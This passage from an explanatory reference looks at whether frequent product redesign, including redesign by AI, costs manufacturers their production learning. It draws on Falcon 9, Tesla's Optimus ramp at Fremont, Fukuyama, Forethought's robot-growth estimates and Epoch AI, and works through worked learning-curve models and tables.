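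SpaceX cites NASA for the widely used claim that the first Falcon 9 cut launch costs to about $2,700 per kilogram in 2010, 85% below the historical average. At that rate, a launch would have cost only $28 million at the first version's capacity. At the current capacity it would cost $62 million, which is much closer to the advertised price, so the figure probably describes a later Falcon 9, and it cannot serve as the starting point of an experience curve.

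Falcon 9 shows that a company can redesign a product several times and then produce a stable version at a much higher rate. It does not show how much production experience the redesigns made obsolete, because SpaceX has not published how many hours each rocket took to build or what it cost.

After settling on Block 5, SpaceX moved much of its redesign work to Starship, a larger rocket meant to be fully reusable, which had made 12 test flights by May 2026. The twelfth flight introduced new versions of the vehicle and its engines, as well as a new launch pad. SpaceX spent $3 billion on Starship research and development in 2025, more than twice the cost of revenue in its space business. Separating the two rockets resembles Abernathy and Wayne's advice to make new products in separate plants, since SpaceX can sell flights on a proven rocket while it makes expensive mistakes developing the next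 one.

The company also has a rule that its engineers first question the requirements, then remove unnecessary parts and steps, improve what is left, speed it up, and finally automate, but only proven processes. This order would reduce changeover costs because the company would buy dedicated tooling after most design changes were over.

### Optimus before production

Tesla intends Optimus to do repetitive or physically demanding work, starting in factories. In October 2025 Musk said that the hardware would keep changing after production began. In January 2026 he said that production ramps up more slowly when a product has more new parts and production steps. In July 2026 he called Optimus the hardest product Tesla had tried to scale up, and said it had no existing supply chain.

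The January statement makes sense for a factory that has to stop when any part is missing. Suppose each new part has a 5% chance of being unavailable in a given week. The factory would have every part it needs in 60% of weeks with 10 new parts, but in only 8% with 50. Spare stock would reduce the effect, and the relationship need not be the exact inverse Musk described. Still, production of something made almost entirely of new parts will usually start slowly.

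Continual hardware changes make this harder if they add new parts, but they could speed up production if they remove parts or replace one that suppliers struggle to make.

Neither Tesla nor its suppliers had made Optimus in quantity, so they had little experience specific to the robot to lose, and a slow start of this kind is not a loss of learning. Tesla's experience with motors, batteries and factories may carry over to the robot.

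### Production at Fremont

Tesla announced on October 21, 2026 that it had started producing Optimus robots in Fremont, California, in a space where it used to make electric cars. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026), Tesla called these robots "the first production-quality bots we've built." By that standard, all the earlier ones were prototypes, however many Tesla had made. Tesla expects to keep improving both the hardware and the manufacturing process.

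Infobae's *Tesla comienza a fabricar robots Optimus* (2026) reports that Tesla announced the start of Optimus production without giving the number of robots built or a date for selling them. Tesla called the operation an "Early Ramp" and set no production target in its written update, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026).

Musk is aiming for 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027, or about a million a year. Ámbito's *No es un auto eléctrico* (2026) reports that he also warned that reaching this rate would take at least a year and that technical problems remained. Ford took more than a decade to reach a similar rate with the Model T, although it had to invent much of its production system. Nobody outside Tesla can tell how far the company is from its target without a count of the robots built so far.

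If Tesla does reach large volumes, the relearning caused by changing the robot now should add little to its total production cost. On an 85% curve, a redesign after the first 1,000 robots that returned unit cost to that of the first robot would add about 0.4% to the cost of making the next million. The same reset after a million robots would add 43%. Tesla therefore has good reason to make major changes early, as SpaceX did with Falcon 9.

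The greater risk is having to change the production lines when the design changes. Tesla says it is building Optimus on high-volume lines, but it also expects to alter the robot. If those lines have a lot of dedicated tooling, a new arm or hand could make expensive equipment obsolete after it has made very few robots, as the larger fuselage of the B-17E did at Boeing. Flexible equipment would reduce the risk, but Tesla has not said how automated the lines are.

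An unfinished design could also delay Optimus, even if Tesla loses no production experience. Tesla still has to make the robot reliable enough to work safely for long periods without frequent repairs. The hands may be the hardest part to finish because they need strength, fine control and durability in a small space. If Tesla limits output because the hands wear out, the existing design is causing the delay, and Tesla will have to redesign the hands because building more of the same robot won't fix them.

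Safety testing may eventually give Tesla a reason to freeze the design, as it did for SpaceX. Factory owners will want evidence that the robot is safe to work beside people, and changing its joints or hands could make some of that evidence out of date.

Optimus has no cost curve yet, and the start of production alone is not evidence for or against Musk's approach. Outsiders would need records of line stoppages, as well as labour hours and the dates of hardware changes, to tell whether missing parts, faulty designs or inexperienced workers were holding up output.

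## Would an AI that keeps improving designs lose production learning?

Tesla's engineers can make only so many changes to Optimus in a month. An AI that did the work of thousands of engineers might propose a better robot every week, and the factory might be unable to make use of most of the proposals. Abernathy and Wayne's thesis suggests an argument in three steps:

1. A factory reaches low unit costs by making one design many times.
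2. Each design change cancels some of the experience that lowered those costs.
3. A company whose AI keeps finding better designs must either leave most of the improvements unused or keep paying the high costs of early units.

Step 1 is only partly true, because scale, better machines and design changes also make products cheaper. Step 2 holds much more in some cases than in others. Boeing kept improving through more than 1,500 changes to the B-17, while the car plant's new models began with the equivalent of a few per cent of the plant's experience. The conclusion therefore depends on how much each redesign saves compared with the value of the production learning it loses.

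### Fukuyama's argument about physical trials

In his October 2025 essay *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama doubts for a related reason that AI will bring explosive growth. Even if machines became more intelligent than people in some respects, he thinks the difficulty of making real objects would still limit growth. A machine could plan a better mousetrap, but someone would have to make it. Designers have always worked by trying an idea, failing and modifying the design, and Fukuyama believes that no amount of intelligence will let a machine simulate how physical objects behave. He adds that manufacturers reach diminishing returns to scale much sooner than software companies, though he counts Tesla as a remarkable success. He still expects AI to bring huge productivity gains.

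His argument would hold with a weaker claim about simulation, and he supports the stronger one only by appealing to the experience of builders and tinkerers. An imperfect simulation can still be useful. If engineers normally build ten prototypes to get one good part, and a simulation rules out eight, they need to build only two. Intel's experience supports a weaker version of the claim. One of its yield problems came from the length of a cooling hose, and engineers are unlikely to simulate something nobody suspects.

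Fukuyama's argument is also hard to combine with the three-step one. If an AI has to wait for physical trials, it cannot redesign a product every week, so factory staff have time to learn how to make each version. If it can predict the results without trials, it can probably predict many of the production problems too, which leaves less to relearn. The worst case requires an AI that can find real improvements without building anything but cannot predict the problems of manufacturing them. This is possible, since software might accurately predict the airflow around a wing but not how a supplier's sealant sets on a humid day.

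### A model of repeated redesign

The following model is original to this reference and extends the earlier break-even calculation from one change to many. A factory redesigns its product after every m units and keeps a share r of its experience each time. If its experience just before one change is E, its experience just before the next is rE + m. After many changes this levels off at

experience before each change = m ÷ (1 − r)

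If a factory changes its design after every 1,000 units and keeps half its experience each time, its accumulated experience never exceeds the equivalent of 2,000 units. If it keeps nine-tenths, the limit is 10,000. A factory that never changes its design has the experience of 100,000 units after 100 runs of the same size.

The table assumes an 85% learning curve. The cost columns compare the average unit in a run with the latest unit from a frozen line, excluding savings from better designs. The other columns show how much each redesign so far must have saved to close the gap.

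| Experience kept at each redesign | Cost in sixth run | Saving needed from each of 5 redesigns | Cost in hundredth run | Saving needed from each of 99 redesigns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 times | 13% | 3.8 times | 1.3% |
| Half | 1.4 times | 6.5% | 2.7 times | 1.0% |
| Nine-tenths | 1.1 times | 1.7% | 1.7 times | 0.6% |

Even if every redesign sends the factory back to unit 1, the saving each one needs to beat a frozen design becomes small in the long run. Savings from redesign compound, so ten redesigns that each save 5% cut cost by 40%, and the next ten cut the remaining cost by another 40%. A frozen design gets cheaper only along its learning curve, where each further 15% cut takes twice as many units as the one before. A product whose redesigns keep saving a steady percentage will therefore eventually cost less than one with a frozen design.

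The savings from repeated redesign may come too late to benefit the company. If each redesign saves 13% but fully resets production learning, the redesigned product matches the frozen one on cost in the sixth run, but the company does not recover the extra cost of the earlier runs until the tenth. If it expects to sell only 5,000 units in total, it should keep the first design.

Changeover costs raise the saving each redesign must achieve. Suppose the first unit costs $100 and each changeover costs $5,000, or $5 per unit in a run of 1,000. If each redesign fully resets production learning, it must save 21% to match the frozen line by the sixth run, or 2.7% to match it by the hundredth. If changeovers never get cheaper, redesigning at this pace eventually stops being worthwhile, however good the designs are. After about 354,000 units, making the frozen product costs less than the $5 per unit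 spent on changeovers. To keep redesigning, the company would have to lengthen its runs or find cheaper ways to change its equipment.

### When the savings shrink

Steady savings are unlikely, because engineers tend to find the easy improvements first. If the first redesign saves 13% and each later one saves a fifth less than the one before, all the redesigns together cut cost by no more than 49%. If production learning also resets fully after every 1,000 units, the average unit always costs at least 20% more than the latest unit from a line with a frozen design, even with no changeover costs.

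If the company freezes the design after the eighth redesign, then after about 800 more units its units become cheaper than those of the line that never changed, and they stay cheaper. Changing the design quickly at first and then freezing it works better here than never changing it or changing it constantly. SpaceX did roughly this with Falcon 9.

Savings might also shrink more slowly, as they do in McNerney and colleagues' trial-and-error model, where cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the number of attempts doubles. If the factory builds every design and loses all its experience each time, repeated redesign eventually becomes cheaper than keeping one design only if doubling the number of designs saves more than doubling the number of units. On an 85% learning curve, each doubling of designs must therefore save more than 15%. If it saves 20%, the redesigned product becomes cheaper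 after about 21 runs, but at 10% it never does.

A company does not have to build every design, though. An AI could test a hundred versions in simulation or in a laboratory and send only the best one to the factory, which would then have one setback for every hundred designs tested. The biggest gap in the three-step argument is its assumption that fast design means fast change on the production line.

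Freezing the design between large improvements helps more if the AI can judge new designs without making them in quantity, because the factory can then have long production runs while the AI keeps designing. If the AI needs data from production lines and customers, design is harder to separate from production, because the AI learns little about a new version until the factory has made many copies. A freeze would then also limit what the AI could learn, since it may learn nothing new from a thousand more copies of a familiar design.

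### When output is growing

The model so far assumes that every run is the same length. In a fast-growing industry, old experience matters less, because each time a company's cumulative output doubles, it makes as many units as in its whole previous history.

Suppose a company redesigns its product once per doubling of cumulative output and restarts the learning curve at unit 1 each time. On an 85% curve, its average unit costs 43% more than it would with an unchanged design over the same units. With ten redesigns per doubling, it costs about 2.5 times as much. Both gaps stay roughly constant as production continues, while the savings from better designs accumulate. With ten redesigns per doubling, a saving of about 4.5% per redesign closes the gap after two doublings.

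Frequent redesign is easier for a growing company than for one with flat sales. Ford had little to gain from delaying a redesign in 1927, when Model T sales were falling and further production would have added hardly anything to its experience. An industry run by AI might instead grow very quickly.

### Robots that build robots

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought, estimates how quickly such an industry could grow. In its scenario, AI systems first direct human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots then take over the physical work, including making more robots. Forethought estimates that with abundant AI labour and today's physical technology, the stock of robots and other machines could double in about a year, whereas the world's robots most recently took six years to double.

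The estimate rests on two rough calculations. First, American manufacturing adds value each year equal to about half of its physical capital, so the capital could reproduce itself in two years. Forethought expects round-the-clock operation and better management to shorten this to a year or less. Second, a robot that costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year would pay for itself in five months. But new factories now take one to two years to build, and rushing them is expensive. Forethought therefore lengthens the estimate to between one and two years, then shortens it to about one because AI would replace some of the human labour in the robot's price.

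After that, growth speeds up as robots become cheaper. If they become twice as easy to make, their number grows twice as fast. Forethought found no reliable experience curve for robots, so it collected figures for other sectors, mostly from Nagy and colleagues (2013) and Bloom and colleagues (2020). The last column gives these figures as progress ratios.

| Sector | Doublings of production needed to halve cost | Progress ratio |
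|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 50–93% |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 50–76% |
| Energy | 2–10 | 71–93% |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 71–87% |
| Agriculture | 2–10 | 71–93% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 79% |
| Moore's law (computer chips) | 0.2 | 3% |
| Robots, according to the investment firm ARK Invest | 1 | 50% |

Forethought concludes from these figures that the number of robots will probably double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. The 85% curve used above halves cost in a little over four doublings, which is within that range.

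How quickly robots become cheaper greatly affects how long growth takes. With a first doubling that takes a year, nine doublings (a 512-fold increase) would take nine years if robots never became cheaper. They would take about seven years if the growth rate doubled after every five doublings, a little over five years if it doubled after every three, and two years if it doubled after every one.

These are experience curves, so they already include the effects of design changes. Hardware makers kept changing their products while reaching a 50–76% slope, so a robot maker that followed the same curve would not have to subtract the cost of its redesigns again. To that extent, the table is evidence against the three-step argument. But it covers only redesign at the pace of human engineers, so we can't tell from it what would happen if a company made ten times as many changes during each doubling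 of output.

The figures for agriculture, the whole economy and Moore's law reflect production learning even less directly, because they are based on accumulated research spending instead of units made. Forethought uses them by assuming that research on robots will double whenever the number of robots does. ARK Invest's figure came without raw data.

If slow progress elsewhere caused some of the historical cost decline in Forethought's table, as it may have in Lafond and colleagues' wartime data, then doubling the number of robots every year would reduce costs less per doubling than the table suggests. AI might also speed up that outside progress, but this is a separate assumption.

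Forethought's discussion of factory costs also shows how expensive rapid redesign could be. If a company has to recover the cost of a factory in one year instead of ten, the yearly charge is ten times as high. The same arithmetic applies when a new robot design makes ten-year equipment obsolete after a year. The company would have to pay that charge however steep its learning curve was.

### A steeper curve or a one-time gain

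Readers of Forethought's note have disputed whether more intelligent designers would follow the same learning curve as people. One reader thought such designers would need fewer doublings of production to halve cost, because they could learn faster and would need fewer experiments. The reply was that an AI that learned ten times as much from every unit would reach the same cost after 10 billion robots that human engineers would reach after 100 billion, but each doubling of production would still cut cost by the same percentage.

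The mathematics supports the reply, given its premise. Multiplying experience by ten at every point on an 85% curve gives a one-time cost reduction of 42%. The AI's advantage would have to keep growing to turn an 85% curve into an 80% curve. It would have to learn 13 times as much as people from the first thousand units and 173 times as much from the first million.

The reader then asked whether a robot factory run by ten-year-olds would just need ten times as much production to reach the same cost. The person replying thought the children might never make a working robot, or might get stuck at a very high cost. Similarly, human engineers might reach a cost they cannot get below, while a more intelligent designer kept lowering it. The reader asked whether experience curves have such plateaus, but argued that if they do, the AI's advantage would keep growing. The reader gave the example of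 rope bridges, which modern engineers can build soundly on the first attempt, while ancient builders might have failed a thousand times first. The person replying guessed that curves flatten near the limits of existing technology, and accepted that better methods of learning might produce very large gains, either all at once or gradually enough to look like a steeper curve.

Both sides argued from thought experiments, and neither had production data that could settle the question. Learning rates differ between companies in the same industry, but a difference over one product's life could be a one-time gain that took a few years to appear.

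A one-time gain doesn't change the tradeoff between redesign and production experience in the model. It makes the frozen product and the redesigned one cheaper by the same share, so each redesign must still save the same percentage. A steeper curve makes redesign harder to justify, so an AI that was very good at learning from repetition would give its owner more reason to keep the same design. On an 80% curve with full resets, each of the first five redesigns must save about 17.5% to match the frozen product, compared with 13% on a shallower 85% curve.

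An AI that kept more of its experience when the design changed would ease the tradeoff. In the model, raising the share of experience retained from zero to 90% reduces the saving needed by the sixth run from 13% to under 2%.

### Ways to keep more experience

An AI could work through many production problems before the factory makes anything, as NUMMI did with its pilot cars. Suppose a simulation provides as much learning as making 100 units. On an 85% curve, it cuts the cost of the first unit by about two-thirds, but the average cost of a 1,000-unit run by only 9%, because most of the run comes after the steep part of the curve. In a 100-unit run, it cuts the average cost by 29%. Simulation is therefore most valuable to a company that redesigns often.

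Simulation is least useful against rare faults whose cause nobody has included in it. If a fault affects one unit in a thousand, a company has a 90% chance of missing it in the first 100 units. It would have to make almost 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A factory that replaces its design every 1,000 units will often retire a version before finding its rare faults, and may carry them into the next one.

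An AI's owner could save up design changes for the next production block, as the wartime bomber factories did. Suppose the AI finds a 3% improvement after every 100 units, and each change sends the factory's learning back to unit 1. A company that adopts every improvement immediately has designs that are 12% cheaper on average than those of a company that adopts ten together after every 1,000 units. But it pays 48% more per unit, because it never gets beyond the first 100 units of any design.

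That example exaggerates the benefit of batching when the changes affect different parts of the product. If ten changes all affect the same arm, batching them saves workers or robots a lot of relearning because they skip nine versions of it. If the ten changes affect ten different parts, batching mainly reduces changeover costs, as it did for the bombers. Some changes also cannot wait for the next batch. For example, a company that discovers a dangerous fault has to fix it at once or stop selling the product.

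General-purpose equipment lets a manufacturer keep more of its production experience and spend less on changeovers when a design changes. A robot that has learned to route cables, tighten bolts and handle soft materials can use those skills on the next product. A 3D printer, which builds a part up in layers from a digital file, needs no new mould when the shape changes.

This flexibility usually raises the cost per unit. Suppose dedicated tools for a part cost $1 million and make each one for $10, while general-purpose robots need no new tools but make each one for $12. The robots are cheaper for runs of up to 500,000 parts, and the dedicated tools are cheaper beyond that. An AI that redesigned the part every 100,000 units would choose the robots, but a company competing fiercely on price might prefer to keep the design fixed and buy the tools.

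Forethought expects the same pressure in robotics. It argues that many of the first robots may be humanoid because existing equipment was built for people, but that companies will eventually gain a lot of efficiency from more specialised machines. If so, the industry would start flexible and become harder to change as it matured, much as Ford did after it left Piquette Avenue.

A company can copy a robot's software to every factory in minutes, whereas a human worker's skill spreads slowly. On an 85% curve, ten equal factories that pool everything they learn have unit costs 42% lower than ten that learn separately. They also recover from a design change in about a tenth of the time, because each factory learns from the output of all ten.

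Factories can use each other's lessons only to the extent that they are alike, which is why Intel adopted Copy Exactly, its policy of making its factories match. Robots that share software will still encounter different floors, parts and humidity. Sharing every change instantly also spreads mistakes to all the factories at once. If one factory out of ten tries a change first, a bad result loses only a tenth of the output, but the other nine have to wait for the result.

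Suppliers may prevent most of the predicted loss by slowing redesign. If a mould takes twelve weeks to make, a factory can change the moulded part only about four times a year, however many designs the AI produces, unless it orders several moulds at once. The AI can still choose the best design available when the company places each order. At Musk's target rate for Optimus, a factory would make 240,000 robots during those twelve weeks, a long production run by the model's standards.

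Safety tests have a similar effect. A company that must run a new robot joint for six months before customers will accept it cannot sell a new joint every week. These delays protect production experience but also keep better designs out of use, so the company still faces the choice in step 3, with fewer options. An AI could shorten some delays by making moulds in its own factories or running more tests at once. But testing how a bearing wears over six months of normal use takes six months, unless engineers can find a faster test that gives the same answer.

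### What a proper estimate would need

None of the sources cited here gives unit costs for a product that an AI redesigned repeatedly during production, so the argument still rests on older cases and on models. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that forecasts about AI have a similar gap, because people have studied how capable AI systems might become but have rarely worked out how hard particular technologies would be to build.

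Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, proposes studies in which researchers would define a specific technology, state their assumptions about the AI systems involved, including their number, speed and access to machines, and then estimate the time or resources required. They could vary the assumptions to see which ones change the answer. Epoch AI regards biological growth rates as weak evidence on their own, but Forethought relies on them for its upper limit on speed, noting that fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks.

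Epoch AI could think of only one public study of the kind it wants. Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system that an economy with plenty of robot labour could build, and found that it could double in weeks. At that speed, a redesign that took three months to reach production would arrive after several doublings, so the builders might do better to keep copying a simple design for a while, even with a better one on the way.

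Studies like this are better at showing that something is possible than at showing what it will cost. Epoch AI gives the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before any rocket reached space. His equation was right, but nobody could use it to work out how many rockets a factory would have to build before a launch became affordable. Epoch AI also admits that it picked successful examples.

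To find out whether an AI that keeps improving designs would lose production learning, a study would have to track the parts, tools and suppliers of one product, such as a robot arm. For each part, it would need to estimate how much production experience still applies after a design change, how long new tools take to arrive, and how many units the factory must make before rare faults appear. Tesla's production records for Optimus would provide some of this data. The same kind of records from a factory where an AI chose the design changes would be a more direct test.
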